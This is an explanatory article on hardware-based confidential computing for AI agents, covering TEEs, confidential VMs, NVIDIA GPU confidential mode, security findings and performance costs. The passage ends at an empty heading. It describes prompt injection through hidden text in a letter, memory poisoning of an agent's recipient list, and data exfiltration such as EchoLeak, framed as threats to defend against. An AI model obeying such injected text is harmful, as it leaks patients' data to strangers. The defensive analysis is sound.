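# Hardware-anchored trust for AI agents: trusted execution environments and zero-trust memory

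## Agents, their memory and the two kinds of attacker

Hardware-anchored trust is an approach to computer security that bases assurances about a running program on the processor rather than on the good conduct of whoever runs the machine. Its main instrument is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region designed to stop the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators from reading or altering the code and data inside. The hypervisor is the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. A mobile-phone standard first formalised the idea of a TEE in 2006. Chip makers have since built TEEs into server processors, and cloud companies rent out those servers. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations had the technology in production and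 another 57% were piloting or testing it.

AI agents are a recent use for hardware-anchored trust. An agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a multi-step task with little or no human intervention between steps. Forough and colleagues adopt a definition in which an agent works through a planning loop, calls external tools, reads and writes a persistent memory, and coordinates with other agents. When the model outputs a request to query a database or send an email, ordinary software around the model executes the request and adds the result to the model's next input.

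In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a discharge agent on a server rented from a cloud company, with a GPU (graphics processor) to run the model. When a patient is about to go home, the agent gathers the notes, drafts a discharge letter and sends it out. Its memory includes the patient's penicillin allergy and a list of permitted recipients (the family doctor and one pharmacy). If the allergy entry disappears, the letter may recommend a drug that harms the patient, and if somebody adds a stranger to the list, the agent sends that person the patient's medical record.

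### Where an agent keeps its state

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it has to store whatever the agent will need later. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The stored material sits in several places.

The context window is the text the model processes on a given call. It consists of the model's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, recent turns of the conversation, and any records the software has fetched. It normally lasts for one session.

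The KV cache is a by-product of processing that text. For every token (a word or part of one), the model's attention layers compute two vectors, a key and a value, and the server keeps them in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The machine therefore holds the patient's notes both as text and as numbers derived from that text, and a hospital that protects only the transcript leaves the second copy unprotected.

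Many agents keep long-term memory in a vector store. An embedding model converts each stored passage into a vector *m* and the agent's query into a vector *q*. The store then returns the few passages with the highest cosine similarity to the query, *q·m* / (‖*q*‖‖*m*‖) (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). The formula does not include who wrote a passage or when, so a forged note about penicillin ranks as high as a true one if the wording is close.

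A log of past sessions records what the agent read, did and was told. Some designs search the log the same way they search the vector store; others keep it as plain files.

The last place an agent holds state is in the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights from later fine-tuning. This state is hard to inspect. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the families of memory and finds that external records give the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, while memory inside the model gives the weakest. For example, the hospital can delete a patient's row from a database, but it may have to retrain an adapter to remove the same patient's data.

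"Agent memory" here means the current context, the KV cache and the records stored across sessions; weights and adapters count as part of the model. The stored records are the biggest security concern. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks external long-term memory as the most security-critical component because it persists indefinitely.

### The host operator and the text attacker

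Two quite different people could harm the hospital's patient through this memory.

The host operator is whoever controls the physical machine and its hypervisor. That may be the cloud company, one dishonest administrator, or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. On an ordinary rented server, the operator can read the allergy, the recipient list and the agent's passwords directly from RAM, and can change them there, without involving the language model.

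The text attacker controls no machine but influences the agent through documents, messages, tool results or queries. For example, a referral letter might contain a line in white type telling the agent to copy the discharge letter to another address. Conventional software keeps its logic separate from its data, so a letter cannot change the program that files it. Forough and colleagues point out that in an agent, the model selects the tools and data based on the content of its context. The attacker therefore doesn't need to get past a login or break encryption. In EchoLeak, an exploit disclosed in 2025, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

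| Where the state sits | How long it lasts | Host operator, on an ordinary server | Text attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | One session | Reads or alters it in RAM | Adds to it through anything the agent reads |
| KV cache | Usually one session | Reads it in GPU memory | Changes it only by changing the context |
| Vector store and session log | Until someone deletes the entries | Copies or replaces the files; reads decrypted entries in RAM | Gets entries written or disclosed through the agent |
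| Weights and adapters | Until someone retrains or replaces them | Copies them | Has no direct route |

Forough and colleagues add two other attackers, a co-tenant who rents a neighbouring slice of the same machine and a compromised peer agent. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists a tenant, a malicious administrator, a physical attacker and the chip's manufacturer. It doesn't list an attacker who only sends text, because it is about hardware that was never meant to deal with one. A hospital that takes its threat model from the hardware literature alone will therefore miss that kind of attacker.

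### What encryption leaves open, and how a TEE closes it

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use, meaning in RAM or the processor while a program works on it. Encryption is routine for the first two. The hospital can encrypt the agent's disk and every connection to it, but the cloud company can still read the virtual machine's memory without restriction, as ANSSI notes. Disk encryption is also weak protection against the cloud company, because the key that unlocks the disk is in RAM while the agent runs.

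The agent also can't simply work on encrypted data, because running a model means multiplying inputs by weights, which requires the actual values of both, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, and secure multi-party computation allows it on data split among several parties. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, so a two-second reply would take between a few minutes and several hours.

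A TEE lets a program work on unencrypted data while keeping everyone else from accessing it. The industry's usual definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It requires some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view data in use inside the TEE, and cannot add to, remove or alter that data or the code. "Outsiders" includes the host's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators and the owner of the infrastructure.

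An encryption engine beside the processor's memory controller protects the agent's data in RAM. When the agent needs the allergy entry, the processor fetches it from RAM and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload. The agent uses the plain value inside the processor, and the engine encrypts it again when it goes back to RAM. The key stays in the hardware, where no software can access it, even at the highest privilege level. The hospital also needs evidence that its agent is running in this protected environment. The hardware provides it through attestation, a signed report of what was started and on what hardware.

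### Enclaves, confidential VMs and the trusted computing base

TEEs for servers protect either part of a single process or a whole virtual machine. Intel SGX takes the first approach, using a protected region called an enclave. The developer puts the sensitive part of the application inside the enclave, while the rest interacts with the operating system and passes data in and out of the enclave through checked channels. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Each of these confidential virtual machines, or confidential VMs, has its own encryption key.

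In practice, they differ in the size of their trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on these components, not that they have been shown to be reliable, and a bug in any of them can undo it. For an ordinary rented virtual machine, the base includes the hardware, the host's firmware and operating system, the hypervisor, and everything the customer runs. A confidential VM removes the host's software from that list. An SGX enclave can also remove the customer's own operating system, which leaves much less to review.

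An enclave has the smaller trusted base, but it suits agents badly. An agent includes a model server, a database client, document parsers and adapters for a dozen tools, and few hospitals will split all that into code that runs inside the enclave and code that runs outside it. SGX also limits enclave memory, and its protection does not extend to a GPU. Developers have tried to avoid the split by running entire applications inside enclaves on top of a compatibility layer, but ANSSI observes that this loses the advantage of a small trusted base. A confidential VM runs the existing software unmodified. With a GPU confidential mode, which brings the GPU inside the same protected boundary, it can also protect the model weights and the KV cache.

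Forough and colleagues note that TDX offers little structure for separating functions once code is inside the protected virtual machine. As a result, the parser that opens a PDF from an unknown sender may run in the same virtual machine that holds the patient records.

Sources differ on which kind of TEE is more common. ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that process enclaves, after a decade on the market, were still more popular in commercial deployments. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (May 2026) calls confidential VMs the most common form. Neither document gives counts, and the consortium promotes the technology. But both describe a shift towards VMs as either expected or under way, and VMs are clearly ahead for agents that use GPUs.

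The customer's trusted computing base also often includes some of the cloud provider's code, because providers commonly supply the firmware that starts a confidential VM. The host is therefore not excluded from trust as fully as the definition suggests.

### How far the protection from the host goes

Sources disagree about how well a TEE protects against a determined host operator. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the American research organisation RAND, repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. ANSSI contradicts this, pointing out that the chip makers themselves exclude physical attacks from what they promise. It also concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, but still recommends turning on confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence.

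ANSSI is the better guide here because it sells nothing and lists the published attacks. Even the Confidential Computing Consortium claims only to keep attacks by the platform's owner from being "economically or logically viable". A TEE therefore protects the hospital well against a curious administrator or an intruder who dumps memory in bulk, but less well against a cloud company that has singled out this one patient. A hospital that fears this should follow ANSSI's advice and choose a provider it trusts or buy its own machine.

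Another limit is that a TEE shields the workload from the host but not the host, or anyone else, from the workload. The consortium's 2026 paper covers only threats from outside and excludes flaws in the guest operating system and the application. If the text attacker gets the discharge agent to run a hostile command, the command runs inside the TEE with all the agent's rights, and the cloud company's monitoring tools cannot look into the agent's memory to detect it. The hypervisor still keeps the virtual machine apart from its neighbours, but limits on what the agent may do have to come from a sandbox or some other control. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of adversarial shell commands succeeded against agents without such isolation, and encrypting the RAM would not have stopped any of them.

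The guarantee does not cover availability, because the host still allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withdraw them at any time. For this reason, Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, exclude denial of service by the host from the Linux kernel's threat model. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, list such attacks on the guest as out of scope for Intel TDX, AMD SEV and Arm's equivalent. Some precautions reduce availability further. If the hospital keeps its decryption keys with a second company so that the first cannot get them, a failure at either company stops the agent, and the ward needs a way to discharge patients by hand.

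### Zero trust

The hospital needs a different kind of defence against the text attacker, and the usual starting point is zero trust, a principle older than agents. Under zero trust, a request is not granted access just because of where it comes from or who owns the device that sent it. John Kindervag coined the name at the research firm Forrester. The standard statement of the principle is SP 800-207, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), as the document is titled, tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside the network. Its rules cover software that requests data as well as human users, so they apply to agents.

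A policy decision point evaluates each request against the organisation's rules, based on who is asking, what they are asking for, and the condition of the requesting device. A policy enforcement point in front of the resource then opens or closes the connection accordingly. Approval for one resource does not extend to another, and it should grant only the privileges that the task needs.

Rose and colleagues explain the alternative with an airport analogy. Passengers go through one security check, and everyone in the departure area is then considered equally safe. Similarly, an agent that authenticates only at the start of a session is trusted for everything it does afterwards, and the text attacker's instruction gets past the check with it. The remedy is to move the check as close as possible to the resource it protects.

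In the hospital, an enforcement point sits in front of the email tool. The white text in the referral letter misleads the agent into requesting that the discharge letter be sent to a new address. The decision point checks the list of permitted recipients and does not find the address, so the enforcement point refuses the request, even though it came from the hospital's own confidential VM with a valid attestation.

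This works only while the list is correct, and the list is stored in the agent's memory. A text attacker willing to wait would target the list first and the letter afterwards. This tactic is called memory poisoning, which means getting false or malicious content stored so that it steers later behaviour. Writes to the list therefore need the same check as outgoing mail, with a rule that only a named member of staff may add a recipient. The allergy entry is harder to protect. A rule can restrict who may change it, but if a doctor copies a false line from a forged letter, the change passes every check.

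## How a GPU is brought inside the protected boundary

The hospital's discharge agent runs in a confidential VM, but its language model runs on a GPU. The VM's encryption covers only the processor and the RAM assigned to the VM, so the host operator can still access the GPU's memory over PCIe, the bus that connects the processor to its devices. That memory holds the model's weights, the KV cache and every prompt.

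GPU confidential mode extends the protected boundary to include the GPU. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The company has published overviews of the design but few specifications, and much of the software is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the design from NVIDIA's open-source drivers, its patents and experiments. The study appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026.

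### Why a GPU needs a confidential VM beside it

A confidential VM treats every device as untrusted. Devices usually read and write RAM directly, a technique called direct memory access (DMA), but the processor keeps them out of the VM's private memory. This causes little trouble with disks and network cards, which only store or carry data. The VM encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer, where the device can read it. A GPU, however, needs the plaintext because it has to compute on the data. The VM therefore has to share a key with the GPU, and it needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and properly configured.

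The GPU's security also depends on the VM. All the agent's code and data start out in the VM, and the VM's driver has full rights to configure the GPU, so an intruder inside the VM also gets access to everything on the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV as a requirement and recommends SEV-SNP, the version of AMD's technology that also protects the integrity of memory. Any flaw in the processor's protection carries over to the GPU, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP.

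NVIDIA's threat model assumes that the host operator can also record or alter PCIe traffic, load different firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one VM to another, or remove it from its slot. As with confidential VMs, the model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring.

Academic designs for confidential GPUs go back to at least 2018, but only NVIDIA could build the protection into its chips. Graviton, one early design, required changes to the GPU's command processor that its researchers could only emulate.

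### How an H100 starts up

The host operator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the card, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The hospital relies on the operator to enable a mode meant to protect it from that same operator, and it can confirm that the mode is on only through attestation.

After the reset, the GPU boots three small security processors in sequence, starting with the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's permanent boot code checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP firmware, and on boards with a separate security chip, that chip checks it too.

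The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver, starts next. Its firmware comes from outside the card. The driver in the confidential VM places the firmware in ordinary, unprotected RAM and sends the FSP its address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures. The host operator could alter the firmware there, but the FSP copies the first stage onto the GPU and verifies the copy's signature before running it. The first stage then copies and checks the main GSP firmware in the same way. Because each check is done on the copy, the operator can't swap the file after a genuine one has passed.

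The last of the three is SEC2, which NVIDIA designed specifically for confidential mode. An NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues says the GSP starts it, but the handover happens inside the chip, where outsiders can't observe it. According to a 2023 NVIDIA talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and signs attestation reports, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider this discrepancy unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

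The driver and the GPU then agree on keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. In the basic form of this exchange, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, the GPU picks *b* and sends *g^b*, and both compute *g^(ab)*, all modulo a large prime. Someone who records both messages can't feasibly compute *g^(ab)*. But the host operator could still pose as the GPU during the exchange, so the VM also has to check the GPU's certificate, which is based on a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacturing.

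From the shared secret, the driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys on an H100:

- Six protect traffic with the GSP, which covers commands, small memory transfers and error reports.
- Another six protect what the VM sends to SEC2.
- The other 32 belong to the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move bulk data. There are eight logical copy engines, and each has separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and the operating-system kernel.

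The GPU also sets aside most of its memory as the compute protected region and leaves a small part unprotected. The engines that run the model may work only inside the protected region, and once an engine has accessed it, any attempt by that engine to reach memory outside causes a fault. Copy engines can move data in and out of the region, but they encrypt whatever leaves, and they decrypt and check whatever enters.

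A firewall blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells that software uses to configure the chip. NVIDIA also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, since the counters can reveal what a program is doing. The server's remote-management controller, which normally gives technicians access to everything in the machine, gets only basic health data about the card.

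The driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which should happen only after a successful attestation. Developer mode weakens this safeguard because a GPU in this mode is already marked as ready, which NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list as a known issue. The mode keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, but a hospital that skips attestation could send it patient data without noticing the mode.

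### One prompt, there and back

Suppose the agent asks the model to draft the discharge letter for the patient with the penicillin allergy.

The prompt starts in the VM's private memory. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU, then encrypts it with a copy-engine key. The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It takes the key *K*, a counter value *IV* and the plaintext *P*, and produces a ciphertext *C* and an authentication tag *T*:

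(*C*, *T*) = AES-GCM(*K*, *IV*, *P*)

CUDA writes *C* and *T* to a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a "bounce buffer") in memory that the VM has deliberately opened to the host and its devices. The host operator can read, copy or overwrite anything in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, recomputes the tag and compares it with *T*. If any bit has changed, the tags differ and decryption fails. Otherwise the copy engine writes the plaintext prompt into the protected region.

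The counter prevents replay. The VM and the GPU each keep a count and increase it after every message. The receiver decrypts each message with its own count and ignores any value sent with it. If the host operator captures a prompt and sends it again, the GPU tries to decrypt it with a later counter value and the tag no longer matches. The counter protects only traffic between the VM and the GPU within one session, so it doesn't prevent a rollback attack on the agent's stored records.

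Inside the protected region, the GPU computes on plaintext at its normal speed and builds the KV cache. The reply returns by the same route under a different key. A copy engine encrypts it and writes it to the staging buffer, and CUDA checks and decrypts it in the VM's private memory.

AES-GCM is unsafe if the same key and counter value ever encrypt two different messages, so long-running systems have to replace their keys. NVIDIA's software can do this on a single Hopper GPU, but the 2025 release notes list key replacement as unsupported for Blackwell and for Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In that mode, the application crashes if it exhausts the counter, and restarting the VM is the only way to get new keys. A hospital that runs an agent for months in this mode should schedule VM restarts.

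Some independent evidence suggests that bulk data does take the encrypted route. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the VM while monitoring the decryption function in OpenSSL, the cryptography library that NVIDIA's software uses. The function ran 17,505 times and processed 8.44 GiB in total, slightly more than the amount copied. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but anyone with the hardware can repeat the measurement.

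A text attacker's hidden instruction makes the same journey and reaches the model intact.

### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers found

Gu and colleagues tested a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential VM protected by SEV-SNP. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and swapped in modified libraries to observe the calls the closed components made. They also examined shared memory from the hypervisor, which the host operator controls. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

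To test the firewall, researchers wrote a program that read the GPU's entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Returning zero almost everywhere also prevents an attacker from telling a protected register from an empty address. The remaining 1,042 fields are harder to assess because NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do. Some registers have to stay accessible so that the host can manage the card, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain why these are exposed. The scan also tested only reads, so it doesn't show which registers the host operator can write to, and write access may matter more.

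They then traced six paths along which data moves between the VM and the GPU.

The driver and the GSP exchange commands and replies through two queues in shared memory. The researchers intercepted these messages and used NVIDIA's development kit to decode 1,588 command types. The driver encrypts each command's content but leaves the metadata in plaintext, including a table of the queues' addresses, the pointers to the next entry to read or write, and a header on each entry with its sequence number and size.

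An attacking host operator first has to find the address table in the machine's memory. This is easy because the table starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page and its first entry is its own address. The operator checks the first value on every page until one matches the address of its page. The operator can then follow the driver's calls as they happen, and when an entry takes up more than one slot, its size reveals the type of command with high accuracy. The operator might also be able to change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues raise this possibility but do not report a working attack.

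Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. Judging by this experiment, the contents are encrypted but the headers are not.

How much the headers reveal about the agent depends on what passes through these queues. Asad and Grunseid write that every piece of work a program submits to the GPU does, which would let the host operator track the timing of the model's work. But Gu and colleagues found that CUDA handles these submissions internally, out of view of the kernel driver, so on the H100 the queues may carry mostly set-up and management calls. NVIDIA could resolve this conflict by publishing the design.

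The driver also exchanges small blocks of data with the GSP. The researchers timed 4,394 of these transfers, 453 reads and 3,941 writes, over the life of one VM. The encryption protected the data, but an observer who times the calls can tell large transfers from small ones. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time was a fixed delay in making the call, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The leak is minor because it reveals only a rough size, and prompts normally travel through the copy engines instead. The researchers recommend giving all calls the same duration or adding random delays.

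When a program on the GPU causes a memory fault by accessing an invalid address, the GSP encrypts an error report and places it in shared memory. The host can count the faults because it can see a pointer move each time. The researchers rate the risk as low because faults are rare.

NVIDIA's unified virtual memory moves pages of data between the VM and the GPU automatically. The VM has to encrypt the instructions for these transfers, and the GPU can't run them until it has instructions for decrypting them. At start-up, SEC2 therefore checks the signature on a small fixed routine and installs it in the protected region. The routine then decrypts and runs each new batch of instructions. The batches are well protected, but SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals are neither encrypted nor signed. An attacker could point SEC2 at different instructions, although SEC2 should reject them because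 they lack a valid signature.

**Memory wiping.** SEC2 also erases GPU memory that a program has released. The driver signs the wipe commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host operator can see when a wipe happens but can't alter the command. The completion signal is unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so an attacker might forge the signal before the wipe finishes. The driver already creates an encryption key for this path but doesn't use it, and the researchers suspect NVIDIA plans to add encryption later.

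The CUDA path matters most to the hospital because it carries the prompts, the weights, and the programs that run on the GPU. It is also the path Gu and colleagues could learn least about, since CUDA's runtime and main driver are closed-source. By intercepting calls to OpenSSL, they could see CUDA fetch the copy-engine and SEC2 keys, but not how it protects each kind of data. They recorded both confidentiality and integrity on this path as unknown, and could only make a reasoned guess about how a secure design would work.

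The study doesn't report recovering any prompts or weights. Its results support the conclusion on the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that confidential mode secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". In the hospital example, the host operator probably can't see the allergy, but can see that the agent is busy and perhaps what sort of operation the GPU is performing.

### GPU memory is not simply "encrypted"

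Asad and Grunseid list three encrypted boundaries in confidential mode: copies over PCIe, the command channel and the links between GPUs. The list doesn't include the GPU's memory, although their introduction says that data stays encrypted there, as descriptions of confidential mode often do. They state that they don't audit any security property.

The H100 keeps data in GPU memory as plaintext and protects it through access control. A firewall keeps the host out, and rules keep the GPU's engines from writing unencrypted data outside the protected region. NVIDIA can justify treating this memory differently from a server's RAM because of its location. RAM modules plug into the motherboard, where an attacker can place a probe between module and socket. The H100's memory is stacked inside the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package is likely to destroy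 the chip.

Against an administrator with only software access, working access control is as good as encryption, because an attempt to read the protected region fails either way. But without encryption as a second layer, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall or firmware gets readable data, and a laboratory that manages to probe the memory also finds plaintext. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Confidential LLM Inference* that running a model in a processor's TEE can be more secure than using a GPU's. A hospital with a small model could consider running it without a GPU.

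According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The entry for the B200, the large data-centre Blackwell model, doesn't mention this encryption. This fits the reasoning above, since the B200's memory is inside the package and the RTX PRO 6000's is not. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys used for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but only in passing, in a paragraph about denial of service, so the remark is too loose to count as a specification. Until NVIDIA documents otherwise, a customer should assume that a B200 stores plaintext in its memory, protected by access control, as an H100 does.

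### Links between GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so servers split them across several. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, usually through switch chips called NVSwitches. These results are computed from the prompt, so they need protection too.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches in a server to a single confidential VM. NVIDIA made it generally available with CUDA 12.8. The mode encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPUs but leaves traffic among the GPUs in plaintext for performance reasons. No other customer shares the links, since one VM gets the whole set, but an attacker who can intercept traffic at the switches or along the links could still read or tamper with the data.

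Blackwell encrypts NVLink. According to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the links have their own cryptographic hardware that works at close to full speed. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur presented the feature as supported in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month limited Blackwell to one GPU per VM. A user in the forum thread later reported a working eight-GPU B200 system with driver version 590. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run models on eight B200s with the encryption on, and NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the newer B300.

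A hospital that needs several GPUs therefore has a clear reason to prefer Blackwell. If a model fits on one GPU, the NVLink difference doesn't matter.

### Direct access without a staging buffer

The staging buffer slows transfers. It is also a source of the leaks described above, because NVIDIA's programmers had to decide separately for each kind of data whether to encrypt it before putting it there. Chip makers have designed an alternative in which the GPU reads and writes the VM's private memory directly.

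Three standards together can bring a GPU inside a VM's protected boundary. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) authenticates the device and sets up keys. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how the VM admits the device into its boundary and removes it. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in the hardware at both ends of the link. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

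To admit a GPU, the host starts an SPDM exchange with a security manager inside the device. A trusted component on the processor side verifies the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the processor lets the GPU access the VM's private memory. On Intel systems, a marker bit on each PCIe packet identifies trusted traffic, and the processor's memory-management unit for devices restricts each device to the VM it belongs to.

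With this design, the command queues could move into private memory, where the host operator couldn't read their headers or change their pointers. The operator could probably still see the timing and volume of traffic. Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU, because a faulty one can reach private memory rather than only the data that the VM sends it through a staging buffer.

The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the new standards. NVIDIA has built support into Blackwell, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as available in some passages and as a future option in another. Later evidence suggests it was still a future option. Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for driver 590, report that both Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version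 6.19, in February 2026. That June, Asad and Grunseid still found staging buffers on their B200s with driver 595.

### Rubin, and the generations compared

Public information about Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is limited. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera processors, as one security domain that includes the links between them. This would allow much larger models to run inside a single protected boundary, but it would put 108 chips and their firmware into the trusted computing base. The page says the system "protects" the GPUs' memory without saying whether it encrypts it. Because the page is marketing material and the IBM and Ohio State experiments covered only the H100, the Rubin claims are best treated as unverified.

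The table shows what each generation does with the hospital's data when confidential mode is on. "Access control" means the data is plaintext but the host is blocked from reading it.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Encrypted over PCIe; access control in GPU memory | Encrypted over PCIe; no documented memory encryption, so assume access control (the RTX PRO 6000 does encrypt traffic to its memory chips) | NVIDIA claims protection in memory and across the rack; method not documented |
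| KV cache | Access control in GPU memory; plaintext if it crosses NVLink | As for weights; encrypted if it crosses NVLink | As for weights |
| Prompts and replies | Encrypted in the VM's RAM and the staging buffer; access control in GPU memory; intermediate results in plaintext over NVLink | Encrypted in the VM's RAM and the staging buffer; assume access control in GPU memory; intermediate results encrypted over NVLink | NVIDIA claims isolation for prompts; method not documented |
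| Traffic metadata | Host can read queue headers, pointers and some completion signals, and can time transfers | Same staging-buffer design, so assume similar exposure; the IBM and Ohio State tests did not cover it | Not documented |

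## What protection costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the computation inside a GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come when the VM sends work or data to the GPU, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the agent's software sends them and how long the GPU computes in between.

### Two delays and a simple model

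A language model generates text in steps, and each step produces one token for every request in the current batch. During a step, the processor submits a series of small programs to the GPU. Each submission is called a launch, and confidential mode adds a delay to every launch because the command goes through an encrypted channel. It also slows bulk transfers between the VM and the GPU, which go through the encrypted staging buffer. For one step:

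added time = *n* × *d* + (*b*/*w*₁ − *b*/*w*₀)

Here *n* is the number of launches, *d* is the extra delay per launch, and *b* is the amount of data transferred. *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the transfer speeds with confidential mode on and off.

Suppose a step has 50 launches and each takes 10 microseconds (µs) longer, adding 0.5 ms to the step. A large model that needs 20 ms per step slows down by 2.5%, while a small model that needs 2 ms slows down by 25%. Over a 300-token discharge letter, the delay adds up to 0.15 seconds with either model, which a doctor wouldn't notice. The percentage matters more to whoever pays for the GPUs, because slower steps mean fewer patients per server.

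Suppose the server also has to move 1 GB of KV cache to the GPU, at 10 GB/s instead of 50 GB/s. The transfer takes 100 ms instead of 20 ms. The extra 80 ms equals the launch delay over 160 steps.

These figures are close to measured ones. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 µs to each launch, raising it from 3.45 to 15.7 µs. With eight GPUs in one confidential VM, each launch took about 31 µs. Yin and Wang found that transfers to a B300 fell from 55 to 11 GB/s, and transfers to an older H200 fell to about 10 GB/s. Newer GPUs compute faster, but protection delays their transfers by roughly the same amount, so the delay takes up a larger share of each step. The same software lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

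Asad and Grunseid also tested the launch part of the model. They wrote a program with about 181 launches per step, and confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the processor can submit in a single launch, the ratio dropped to 1.04. Real model servers usually record only parts of a step. With vLLM, a widely used server, a nine-billion-parameter language model needed about 185 launches per step. At 12 µs per launch, the predicted increase was 2.2 ms. The measured increase was 2.28 ms, from 4.51 to 6.79 ms.

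### When copies stop overlapping with computation

Yin and Wang explain a similar slowdown differently. They profiled a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300 and traced almost the entire loss to 1,138 small copies from the VM to the GPU. Each copy took 32 µs on average with confidential mode off and 1,389 µs with it on. They ruled out launches as the cause.

Model servers normally start a copy and carry on with other work while it runs. In confidential mode, the processor has to wait for the copy to finish, which delays the next step. The formula above omits this delay, which is the largest source of slowdown for some servers. vLLM's default scheduler relies on overlapping copies with other work. When Yin and Wang turned off that scheduling with a single setting, throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode.

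The two teams disagree on how much of the loss comes from launches. Yin and Wang inferred how long each copy took from timings inside the VM, without tracing the driver or the GPU's copy engines. Both teams agree that the remedy is to keep small copies from holding up the next step. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 results are single runs, and both teams work for companies with an interest in confidential computing.

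### The B200 benchmark

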